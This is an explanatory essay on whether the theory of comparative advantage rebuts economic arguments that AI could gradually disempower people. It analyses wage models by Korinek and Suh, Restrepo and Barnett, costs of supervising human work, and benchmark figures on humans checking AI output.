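# Comparative advantage as an objection to the economic case for gradual disempowerment

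## The economic argument and the objection to it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them, without any sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and four co-authors described the idea in a January 2025 paper. A well-known reply to the economic part of their case comes from trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good when it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than someone else. Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative the producer gives up. Even a person whom a machine outperforms at every task has a comparative advantage in something, and proponents of the reply conclude that there will always be human work worth buying. The economics blogger Noah Smith gave this reply its best-known form in March 2024, before the paper appeared.

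Most of the dispute is about how much that guarantee matters. A trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them poor, or without any say in how the economy runs.

### Why the economy serves people, and why it might stop

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version of the paper in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that large social systems keep working for people largely because they cannot run without people. People exert some control explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. The rest is a by-product of the systems' dependence on them. Firms have to pay the workers they need, workers spend what they earn, and firms that want the money make things workers like. This loop can operate without anyone planning the economy for human benefit.

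The loop depends on labour being scarce, which it has not always been. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by which input limited output. Before industrialisation, that input was land. Population grew until one more worker produced barely enough to live on, and in purely economic terms that worker was dispensable. Industry changed this because people could build machines far faster than the population could grow. Labour became the scarce input, and wages rose with output, which grew about twenty-fold in the advanced countries. Korinek writes industrial output as Y = A·F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, and robots to match, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is machines. Employers can then use machines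 in place of workers, and machines can be mass-produced.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace human labour through ordinary business decisions, without any plot or malfunction. Duvenaud told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that competition would drive this process even if everybody preferred to keep people in charge and every AI system faithfully followed its owner's instructions. He also expects investment to shift from people to machines. He thinks universities exist because educating people pays, and that investors will ask why they should fund human skills that earn less than machines do.

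So far the replacement barely shows in the aggregate figures. Smith points out in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that employment among Americans of prime working age remains close to its record high, although most Americans expect AI to compete with workers. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the process is well under way, but it has less force against Kulveit and colleagues, whose projection, described below, begins with a period of rising wages.

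If AI does replace human workers, a smaller share of the economy's income is paid as wages, so workers account for a smaller share of spending. Firms then turn to other customers: the owners of AI, other firms, governments, and perhaps AI systems buying on their own account. Workers can still choose what to buy, but their choices matter less and less to sellers. Kulveit and colleagues add that economic power shapes culture and politics, so losses in one domain speed up losses in the others. They make a parallel argument about states, which also depend on their citizens' work.

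The step from lost wages to lost income is open to challenge, since people could own shares in AI companies or live on public transfers. A population with a large enough claim on the profits would still direct production through its spending. The argument therefore works only if few people hold such claims, or if the claims will not last once their holders have nothing else to bargain with.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. Suppose wages make up 60 of every 100 units of output today, and output then grows tenfold while total wages only double. Workers would be twice as rich, but their share of output would fall from 60 per cent to 12. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is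 rich. An objection that rules out absolute disempowerment may not rule out relative disempowerment.

### The chart of rising and collapsing wages

The paper's one chart shows wages rising slightly and then collapsing while total output grows rapidly. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the chart to a simulation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024). The simulation treats all work as very small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. People can do every task, while machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises each year. Production needs some of every task, so a shortage of any one limits total output.

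In the scenario behind the chart, machines can do every task after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, because cheap machine work on the simple tasks makes human work on the remaining ones more valuable. Wages then collapse before the 20 years are up. From that point, a unit of labour earns exactly what a unit of capital earns, and the economy settles into growth of 18 per cent a year.

It may seem odd that wages collapse while there are still tasks that only people can do. The reason is a condition that anyone can check by hand. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can perform. Labour earns more than capital only as long as

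K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ),

which means that each automated task has more capital working on it than each remaining task has labour. Korinek and Suh begin their simulation with Φ at about 0.61, capital at 4.6 and labour at 1, so the left side is 4.6 and the right side about 1.6. Labour is comfortably scarce. If the stock of capital never grew, the two sides would meet when machines could do 82 per cent of tasks. Beyond that point there are more workers than the last human-only tasks can absorb at the old pay, some of them have to compete with machines directly, and the premium for being human is gone. Investment delays this moment, but in a world where machines eventually do everything it cannot prevent it.

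The chart's result depends on the assumption that human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh also ran a scenario with no maximum, in which ever harder tasks always remain, output grows at about 2 per cent a year and wages keep pace indefinitely. In another scenario, rapid automation makes wages collapse, but some hard-to-automate tasks remain, and after about nine years enough capital has built up for wages to recover. The chart therefore illustrates what full automation would do to wages but is not evidence that full automation will happen. Nottingham was at first drawn to the scenario with no maximum, but then gave weight to the economist Phil Trammell's point that as long as human wages are a significant cost, somebody has an incentive to automate the work.

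Kulveit and colleagues do not discuss comparative advantage in the section of their paper that makes this economic case, and a reader trained in economics is likely to notice the omission.

### How comparative advantage works

Suppose an AI and a human can each write reports or cook meals, and the AI is twenty times better at reports and five times better at meals. Economists say the AI has an absolute advantage in both tasks. Smith also calls this a competitive advantage.

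| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | What one meal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 | 2 reports |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half a report |

Who should do what depends on the last column. When the AI cooks a meal, it gives up two reports it could have written in that time. The human gives up only half a report, so the human should do the cooking, despite being slower at it.

Suppose they do not trade. The human splits the hour and ends up with one meal and half a report. The AI, or whoever owns it, also wants one meal, so it spends six minutes cooking and the rest of the hour writing 18 reports. Now suppose they trade at one report per meal. The human cooks for the whole hour, keeps one meal and trades the other for a report, gaining half a report. The AI writes 20 reports, trades one for a meal and keeps 19, gaining one. Together they have the same two meals as before and one and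 a half more reports. Both would gain at any rate between half a report and two reports per meal.

The theorem of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade for the same two parties at the same time, not life after AI with life before it. A person who earned a good salary writing reports until the AI arrived may be far worse off cooking, but the theorem still holds because they are better off cooking and trading than refusing to trade. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, the principle identifies which party should do which task to maximise output, but doesn't determine what anyone gets paid. The same essay describes a tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to demonstrate the principle for AI and human workers, and reports that Krier accepts that comparative advantage is not enough to ensure that people flourish.

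The guarantee also depends on three conditions. First, each side keeps its own inputs, so the human has an hour, a stove and some food whatever the AI does. If the AI's owner can outbid the human for the stove, the human is worse off without trade than before, and a guarantee of doing no worse than that loses its value. Second, either side can decline to trade. Third, trading itself takes no time or resources. This matters because the whole gain is one and a half reports, and if the AI spent an hour instructing the cook and checking the food, it would produce 20 fewer reports.

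The example also depends on the AI having only one hour. If its owner could cheaply run a second copy to do the cooking, getting a meal would no longer mean giving up reports. Smith's essay is largely about why AI time might stay scarce.

### Smith's case for plentiful, well-paid work

Smith (2024) wrote *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* for the engineers, founders and investors of the AI industry, many of whom had told him that their technology would make workers obsolete, as cars did horses. He starts by reminding them that automation has not driven wages down so far. The median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and people now do a much wider variety of jobs than their ancestors did. He then grants that AI may one day do everything better than people, but argues that most people might still have good jobs. He does not rest this argument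 on the past record.

Smith opens with the example of Marc, a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He credits the example to Greg Mankiw's textbook and, before that, to Paul Samuelson. Marc still employs the secretary because typing would take time away from deals, which are worth far more. The secretary keeps the job because there is only one Marc. Smith calls this kind of limit a producer-specific constraint, meaning that it binds one kind of producer and not the other.

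For AI, he argues, the equivalent is compute, the computing capacity AI runs on. However fast companies build data centres, compute is finite at any given moment, so every use of AI displaces another. Human brains and muscles use no compute. Smith supposes that one gigaflop of compute, running an AI doctor for an hour's appointment, produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. On those two numbers alone, the human would be out of work. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. Having the AI see the patient instead would be justified only if the human could produce more than $1,200 in the freed hour. Smith reposted the full argument on Noahpinion in 2026, with a new preface, as *Plentiful,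 high-paying jobs in the age of AI*.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that no spare gigaflop is available for much less than $2,000. If a clinic could rent another one for $500, it could run the AI doctor and come out $500 ahead, which is more than the $200 it would make from the human doctor even if she worked for free. The two options break even at a rental price of $800. Smith answers that compute will never be cheap relative to what it can earn, because AI's opportunity cost rises without limit as AI makes society richer, and the whole case depends on that claim.

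Smith's further argument, that people will be highly paid, rests on growth. If AI expands the economy by 10 or 20 per cent a year, society soon becomes very rich. He suggests that at $10 million of output per person, rich customers will readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. That may be so, but a rich customer still has no reason to pay $300 if a machine will give the same haircut for $5. This argument also requires AI to have more valuable uses elsewhere, or customers to want a human for the job.

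### The limits Smith set himself

Smith warns in the essay that "possible" does not mean "guaranteed", and the example that worries him most is the horse. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers fell steeply after the motor vehicle arrived. He attributes the decline to their use of urban land and human time, both of which had become more valuable in other uses. Food was not the problem, he says, because calories were getting cheaper.

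Compute limits only AI, but people and AI both need energy. If owners of AI can turn more energy into more compute, they may bid up the price of energy until ordinary people cannot afford fuel, manufactured goods or food. Smith points to milder precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the water of the Colorado River while nearby households sometimes run short, and historians think that growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. In the theorem's terms, the weaker party has failed to keep its own inputs. Kulveit and colleagues would call this absolute disempowerment, so Smith describes the same outcome as they do while arguing the other side.

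He doubts that it will happen, for two reasons. First, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, a pattern known as Rock's Law, while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy is limiting compute. A bottleneck in chip-making does not divert resources from human consumption. Second, he thinks governments would tax the owners of AI or limit its use of resources before they let their populations starve. Kulveit and colleagues would be less ready to accept this second reason, because they expect governments to become less responsive to their citizens as they need them less.

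Smith lists three other worries that comparative advantage does not remove. Doctors and hairdressers might get a 10 per cent raise while a handful of people who own the AI infrastructure become quadrillionaires, which would amount to relative disempowerment. Comparative advantage might also shift faster than people can retrain. If AI took over medicine for ten years and humans then took it back, medical schools would have withered in the meantime. Finally, the essay assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, but Smith acknowledges that AI might come to own its means of production.

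Smith's 2026 preface makes the conditions more prominent. He complains that most readers took him to promise good jobs however capable AI became, when he had claimed only that such jobs were possible, and that one thing that could secure them was a constraint on AI that does not apply to people. He now names two such constraints, limits on compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use, and says that both amount to restricting data centres. He writes that the post can be read as a case for limiting them by law, though perhaps not with the hard cap that Bernie Sanders wants. This is a considerable shift in emphasis from 2024, when the scarcity that protects workers looked like a fact about chip-making and he left open whether governments would need to act at all. Now legislators may have to create part of that scarcity. In another Noahpinion post, *Salarymen, specialists,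 and small businesses*, he allows that AI may replace all human jobs in the medium to long term, "or maybe not".

### How the two arguments came together

Smith was answering technologists who expect human obsolescence. His argument predates the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and he made no claim about who would direct an economy in which people still had jobs. Others, including Duvenaud, raised comparative advantage as an objection to gradual disempowerment. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud said that many listeners disagree with the thesis at its first step because they suspect a "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. He conceded that, because of comparative advantage, people will in principle be employable "at some wage", but he objected that this may not hold in practice, since the trouble of employing them may cost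 more than their work is worth.

In an update to his essay, Smith recommends the same paper by Korinek and Suh from which Kulveit and colleagues took their chart. He correctly reports that wages in the paper's model collapse suddenly but stay above zero. However, he says the collapse happens when machines take over the last task, whereas in the simulation it happens earlier, while some tasks still need people. Kulveit and colleagues use the simulation to show that wages could collapse, while Smith uses it to show that they would not fall to zero. The wage floor in the model equals what a unit of capital earns, which has no fixed relation to what a person needs to live on.

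## How low the wage can fall

Once AI can do every job, how much people can earn depends on what an employer would pay for a machine to do the same work and on what workers have to pay for land, food and equipment.

### The most an employer will pay

Pascual Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with only two inputs, people and compute. For each kind of work, a number α gives the compute a machine needs to match one hour of a person's work. If people put in L hours and machines use Q units of compute, together they complete this much work:

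L + Q/α

In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work. α may still be so large that using a machine is possible but wasteful. Restrepo treats a therapist's human touch this way, reasoning that enough extra compute could make up for its absence. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and logistics as likely examples. Other work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, is supplementary, because growth can continue even if the amount of it stays fixed. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

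Y = A(Q + H),

where H is the compute it would take to replicate every worker, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. The wage tends to A times the compute needed to replicate the worker. Suppose a machine needs 50 units of compute to match an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit adds 40 cents to output. No employer will pay the accountant more than $20 an hour, and competition between employers will stop the wage from settling below that.

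Better software does not necessarily lower this ceiling. If every task needed half as much compute, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and the accountant would still earn $20. Accountants would earn less if machines improved faster at accounting than at other tasks.

Supplementary jobs that nobody has automated pay less than the ceiling, since otherwise employers would automate them. Restrepo explains that people still do these jobs because so many workers are available that wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

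Restrepo notes that this result seems to contradict David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, since one might expect AI and people to each specialise if they trade. He replies that if only people did some essential task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the economy would become badly unbalanced. He adds in a footnote that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise. In the original example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a very large country may make both goods, and its costs then set the price at which they trade.

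In the earlier example of reports and meals, the AI gave up two reports for every meal it cooked and the human gave up half a report, so any price in between suited both. Now suppose there are a million AIs, and their owners want more meals than the human can cook. Some AIs have to cook, so the price of a meal is two reports, whoever cooks it. This is the best price that comparative advantage allows the human cook. At two meals an hour, the cook earns the equivalent of four reports, which an AI can write in 12 minutes. The cook's hourly wage can't exceed the value of those 12 minutes of AI time, however much the rest of the economy grows.

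### Does AI time keep getting more expensive?

Smith argues on Noahpinion that AI time will become ever more valuable because a richer society wants more from AI. If he is right, a wage equal to twelve minutes of AI time would be a good one.

With fixed technology, Restrepo's model gives a different result. The price of a unit of compute settles at the constant A, because it depends on the least valuable use that still gets compute. In Smith's example, a gigaflop earned $2,000 in engineering, but owners will keep moving compute into engineering until one more gigaflop earns no more there than anywhere else. Smith is right that the opportunity cost never falls to zero and that demand grows as society gets richer. But in this model society gets richer because the supply of compute has grown, and output grows at the same rate as compute.

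His claim is stronger if technology improves. In the second half of the paper, AI also does scientific research, and A is multiplied by a level of technology, Z, that rises as compute grows. Each unit of compute then produces more every year, and the formula implies that wages in production rise too. Wages can therefore keep growing as long as discoveries continue, but greater demand for AI would not be enough to sustain that growth.

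The model takes the growth of compute as given, but companies decide how much to build. They can also run another copy of an AI, so one more task costs only the chips and electricity for that copy, however valuable the first copy's work is. If companies can build data centres freely, competition should push the price of compute down towards the cost of supplying it. Korinek and Suh similarly expect that compute may earn very high returns while it is scarce, perhaps for a long time, but may eventually earn the same as any other capital.

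Compute is scarce for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. This supports Smith's argument in the short run, but high prices also encourage companies to build more compute.

### How fast labour's share could shrink

Even if wages hold steady, they become a smaller part of a growing economy. In Restrepo's model, the labour share can be no larger than

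H / (Q + H),

which is the compute needed to replicate all workers, divided by that amount plus all the compute that exists. He cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. For eight billion people, H would be roughly 10^26 to 10^28, so at present the formula allows a labour share of almost 100 per cent. Restrepo gets a collapse by looking far ahead, to an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second.

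More recent figures for AI chips alone are higher than his total. By Epoch AI's count, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, those chips could perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second in total. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) uses a similar figure, 10^22. Even on the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, compute would still have to grow about 4,000-fold before the limit on the labour share fell to half.

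However, H depends on how much compute a machine needs to do the job, which may be far less than a brain uses. Bara estimates that language models need 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second to reason, and that robots need 10^15 to 10^18 for skilled physical work. The table, which counts the whole population as workers and starts from 2 × 10^22 operations a second, shows how much this matters.

| Compute to match one person (operations a second) | Compute to match 8 billion people | Highest possible labour share | Years until the limit is 50%, if compute triples every year |
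|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 8 × 10^27 | almost 100% | 12 |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^25 | almost 100% | 7.5 |
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 80% | 1 |
| 10^12 | 8 × 10^21 | 29% | already below 50% |

The formula applies only once AI can do every kind of work, which it cannot do today. The bottom rows show that if such AI needed little computing power to run, the existing stock of chips could be enough to push the labour share down a long way.

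Compute did triple in 2025, but that pace may not last. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, the 12 years in the top row would become 14.

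Bara also shows how labour could keep a substantial share of income. If machines can never do some essential physical task, the labour share can settle at a positive level however much compute there is. In his numerical example, physical work can be automated, but it is very expensive to do so. The labour share stays near a half for decades, and machines can take over the physical work after about 92 years. But Bara assumes that compute grows by only 22 per cent a year. If it tripled every year, machines could take over the physical work after 17 years.

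### Can people fall back on the old economy?

Restrepo proves that a falling labour share need not mean lower wages. Total wages in his model never drop below their level before AGI. A small group of workers who moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way could earn the old wages there. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most to output, so they must be earning at least as much outside the zone.

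This result applies to workers as a group, and individuals can still lose badly. Restrepo expects sudden drops in pay if new algorithms set the pace of automation, because machines would then take over a kind of work as soon as they could do it. If a shortage of compute sets the pace, workers have time to move to other work.

The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if the zone must compete with the AGI economy for any other input, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

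A simulation by Korinek and Suh shows how automation can lower wages by raising the rent on machinery. Their starting values imply that a worker uses 4.6 units of machinery, each renting for about 0.16, to produce about 2.1 units of output, which leaves a wage of about 1.4. After full automation, a unit of machinery rents for 0.5 and a worker also earns 0.5. Workers who tried to carry on as before would owe 2.3 in rent, which is more than they produce. The exact size of the fall means little, since Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of machinery and a unit of labour are equally good at automated tasks. But a worker who owned the 4.6 units of machinery would take in 2.8 from rent and wages together, and would be better off than before. Restrepo makes the same point about land, arguing that AGI would still raise the combined income from labour and other scarce inputs because "we own these other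 factors just as we own labor", though this is little help to people who own only their labour.

Rent can ruin the cook in the same way. Suppose cooking requires a plot of land to grow the food, and the rent rises to 1.5 meals an hour because a data-centre company wants the site. The cook still makes two meals an hour and still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but now keeps only half a meal an hour, or four meals over an eight-hour day. That is enough to eat. If the rent rises to 1.9 meals an hour, the cook keeps less than one meal a day. Switching to writing reports would not help if that also takes up expensive space.

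### When subsistence stops being a floor

In the pre-industrial economy, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because some workers would starve and the shortage of labor would push wages back up. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that AGI would prevent this recovery, because machines could replace the workers who starved. The lowest possible wage would then depend on the energy needed to run a machine, which he expects to cost less than feeding a person. He concludes that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food.

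His formula for output is

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c,

where A is now the level of technology, L counts human and AI workers together, K is other capital and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to one. This gives two ways for wages to fall.

In the short run, AI workers may multiply faster than the buildings, railways and equipment they need. If a is 0.6, ten times as many workers sharing the same capital would cut the wage by 60 per cent. Barnett thinks faster innovation could well outweigh this effect for many years.

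In the long run, capital can grow to match the number of workers, but the supply of land is fixed. How much this lowers wages depends on the share of income that goes to land. If that share is 10 per cent, a thousandfold increase in both workers and capital would cut the wage in half, and a single doubling of technology would restore it. Land alone therefore lowers wages slowly, unless its share rises as it becomes scarcer. Korinek and Suh find a quicker effect when they add a fixed resource with the same 10 per cent share to their scenario of gradual automation. Wages would otherwise rise forever in that scenario, but with the fixed resource they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour earns no more than capital. This happens because the shortage of the resource discourages investment in the machines that would have kept labour scarce.

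Barnett's long-run case also requires technology to stop improving. He points out that growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think growth must end eventually, but not that it will end within a century.

He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The first figure must rest mainly on the short-run argument about capital, since he thinks technology is still far from its physical limits. He accepts that regulation, a preference for human service or distrust of AI managers could keep wages up. He also stresses that he is forecasting wages, not welfare, because people could live on investments, government support or charity.

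The horses that worried Smith are the obvious historical case. The world has about 40 per cent fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90 per cent fewer. Growing scarcity did not make the remaining horses valuable enough to reverse the decline, because engines did their work instead. Barnett expects the same correction to fail for people. The comparison has limits, since people, unlike horses, can learn new trades, own shares in the companies that replace them and vote for pensions. Many of the remaining horses are kept for sport and leisure, and some customers may similarly keep paying for human waiters or musicians.

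### Where Smith and a critic agreed

Smith published his essay on Noahpinion on 17 March 2024, and within days he was discussing it by email with the blogger Steve Newman. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman argued that a ruler who cared only about material wealth would spend every spare resource on chip factories. Such a ruler could cover farmland with solar panels and use the electricity that lights people's homes for construction. Newman asked why the ruler would use any of that land or electricity to support less efficient human workers.

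Smith replied that whether the limit on compute will last depends on technology. Newman also questioned Rock's Law, which Smith had used as evidence for such a limit. Newman wrote that even if each new chip factory costs more than the last, the world economy can keep building them, and if the newest kind becomes unaffordable, companies can build more of the previous kind. Smith answered "Yep." This weakens Smith's case considerably, because rising factory costs may slow the growth of compute without stopping it.

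Smith and Newman agreed that there should be plenty of work for people if some natural limit prevents the efficient creation of ever more AI, though Newman did not expect a serious one. A legal limit on the energy used by data centres could have the same effect. Alternatively, governments could share out wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. They agreed that without any of these, a potentially large part of the population would become destitute, but both thought this avoidable. Smith was thus already suggesting limits on data centres a week after his essay appeared, two years before he put the idea at the top of his repost.

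Smith added that these measures are unnecessary if some skills remain unique to people. Korinek and Suh find that society could also create such work deliberately, by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people. With enough reserved jobs, wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. They also find that slowing automation can benefit workers, but that the amount of lost output grows over time.

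### The optimists' replies to Barnett

Counting AI as capital is not enough to answer Barnett. Capital has raised wages since the Industrial Revolution by making workers more productive, but Korinek and Suh treat AI as capital and wages in their simulation still collapse. A better reply is that AI workers would also build the factories and equipment they need. In Barnett's formula, wages stay the same if capital grows as fast as the workforce and land does not matter. Natural resources currently receive a small share of income, so a fall below subsistence in the near future would need some other cause, such as a long delay in building that capital.

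Barnett makes a different optimistic case in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), a later essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. He and his co-authors accept that wages may fall below subsistence but expect most people to become much richer. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

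None of this relies on comparative advantage, because the income comes from owning assets or from the state. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who have almost no capital when full automation arrives might starve. They consider the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most people live elsewhere.

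## The costs of employing and overseeing people

The theorem of comparative advantage assumes that exchange costs nothing. In practice, an employer has to find a worker, explain the job, check the result and fix any mistakes. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. If they exceed the value of the work, the employer won't hire anyone, even though both sides still have their comparative advantages.

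### When a person is worth hiring

Let v be the value of the compute that an hour of human work saves, which is the most an employer would pay for it. Let c be the hourly cost of hiring, instructing and checking the person, and s the subsistence wage. A person can live on the work only if

v − c ≥ s.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is $4 and s is $2. If v is $10, the person can earn up to $6. If v is $5, an employer can pay at most $1, which is too little to live on. If v is $3, the employer would lose money even if the person worked for nothing, so no trade takes place. The $5 case is awkward for Smith's side of the argument because the worker still needs other income to survive, even though the trade benefits both parties.

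A rise in the price of AI time, which Smith relies on, does not always raise people's pay. If an AI does the supervising, c is also an amount of AI time, so it rises along with v. The cook in the earlier example saves the AI's owner 12 minutes of AI time an hour. If the AI spends 15 minutes of every hour giving instructions and tasting the food, hiring the cook loses the owner three minutes of AI time an hour, whatever that time is worth. If supervision takes only two minutes, the cook can earn up to the value of ten minutes of AI time for each hour worked, and a higher price for AI time means higher pay.

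### The case that people will be too much trouble

Duvenaud accepts comparative advantage in principle, but argued in his January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that c will outgrow v. He calls people "pretty unreliable and kind of a pain to employ". He says employers do not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, though he adds that hiring them is illegal anyway. He imagines a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge when machines are better at surgery, and compares this to letting a child who is visiting a parent's workplace operate. He says comparative advantage fails in practice for two reasons, but clearly states only this one.

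The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that machines may eventually do everything for less than it costs to feed a person, which would put v below s. Barnett expects this too. Wiblin also suggests that people may lower output by making AI systems wait for them and correct their errors. He expects this to happen late, after machines have become much more capable than people and firms have rebuilt their factories and offices around them.

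The surgeon is Duvenaud's better example because c includes the expected cost of mistakes. Suppose a human surgeon loses one more patient in every 1,000 than a machine does, and the hospital values a life at $10 million. Each operation by the human then has an extra expected cost of $10,000. If a human cook burns one more dinner in every 1,000 than a machine does, the extra cost per dinner is almost nothing. The argument is therefore stronger for jobs in which mistakes are expensive.

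The example of the 12-year-olds is less convincing. Nineteenth-century mills employed many children of that age because it was profitable, and it took legislation to stop them.

Kulveit has pointed to two further frictions. AI systems may work too fast for people to keep up, and they may communicate through internal numerical representations that people cannot read. He compares our position to that of five-year-olds, who have a comparative advantage in something but are still unemployable in a modern economy. Speed matters most when many steps depend on each other. If an AI system completes a job in 100 steps of one second each, a person who takes ten minutes over one of them stretches the job from under two minutes to nearly twelve. Speed matters less for work such as haircuts, where only the customer has to wait.

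AI could also reduce these costs by translating for people, explaining jobs to them and checking their work. *Tendem* (2026) describes a service in which an AI agent does the routine steps of a job and passes those that need judgement to human experts. In the company's own test on 94 freelance tasks, the service produced good results in 74.5 per cent of cases, more than AI or people achieved alone, and its median time was 53 per cent shorter than the freelancers'. How much AI can reduce these costs depends on how much easier it is to check work than to do it. An AI can easily see whether a floor is clean, so supervising a cleaner takes little effort, but if it has to redo accounts to check them, employing an accountant saves it no work.

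### People as checkers of AI

People also have to check AI's work, and at present this often costs more than using AI saves. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, compared AI models with experienced professionals on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt, at a cost of $86.

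GPT-4o beats the human version 12.5 per cent of the time. If an expert redoes every task the AI loses, using GPT-4o saves about $45 of work per task but costs $86 in checking, so it is not worth employing. GPT-5 wins 39 per cent of the time and saves about $141 for the same $86 in checking, which makes the work 1.18 times cheaper. A comparison that ignored checking would make GPT-5 look 474 times cheaper. Assuming that the expert redoes every losing task is strict, since reviewers thought many of the losing attempts were good enough to use.

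Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a general case for human work on this need for checking. They argue that as AI makes production almost free, the scarce input becomes the human time available to verify what is produced. They reject Restrepo's conclusion that people won't be missed, and expect pay to move towards those who verify AI's work and take responsibility for it. Smith made a related point in *The Verification Crisis*, an episode of the podcast High Signal, saying that AI agents are better at generating work than at verifying it. Some firms already have people check AI's work. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, reports that at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, AI now drafts the memos that junior lawyers used to research and write, and the juniors check the drafts.

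Checking work may not employ as many people as doing it. In the OpenAI figures, a review takes about 27 per cent as long as the task, so the same experts would stay busy only if clients wanted nearly four times as much work. Demand might grow that much once the work became cheaper, but this is not guaranteed.

Catalini and colleagues themselves call the present arrangement, in which human experts check AI's work, "dynamically unstable". Juniors become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work cuts off the supply of people who can check AI in future. They cite research that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The experts who correct AI also produce the data that developers use to train AI to replace those experts.

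Firms will also be tempted to have AI check AI's work, or to skip checking altogether. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks and create false confidence. The temptation grows as models improve. If GPT-5 had succeeded at every task in the OpenAI test, dropping human review would have cut the cost of a task from about $87 to under $1.

### Does a person improve the result?

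Employers have a lasting reason to pay for human checking only if AI with a person does better than AI alone. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) made this comparison on 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Expert freelancers broke each job into 5 to 20 criteria, and a job counted as complete only if the AI met every one they had marked critical or important. When the AI failed, a freelancer could explain what was wrong and the AI tried again.

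| Model | Jobs completed by AI alone | Jobs completed after one round of human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

The AI never got a second attempt without feedback, so part of the gain may come from trying again. Yi and colleagues work for Upwork, which has an interest in finding that people help.

Their rule is still useful. Feedback is worth buying when the value of the finished job exceeds the extra cost divided by the increase in the chance of success. If feedback costs $10 and raises that chance by 11.5 percentage points, as it did for Claude, it is worth buying for jobs worth more than about $87. If a better model gained only one point from the same feedback, the job would have to be worth more than $1,000. Models have improved a good deal since these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the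 model of that name outscores its predecessor on computer tasks while taking about 47 per cent less time.

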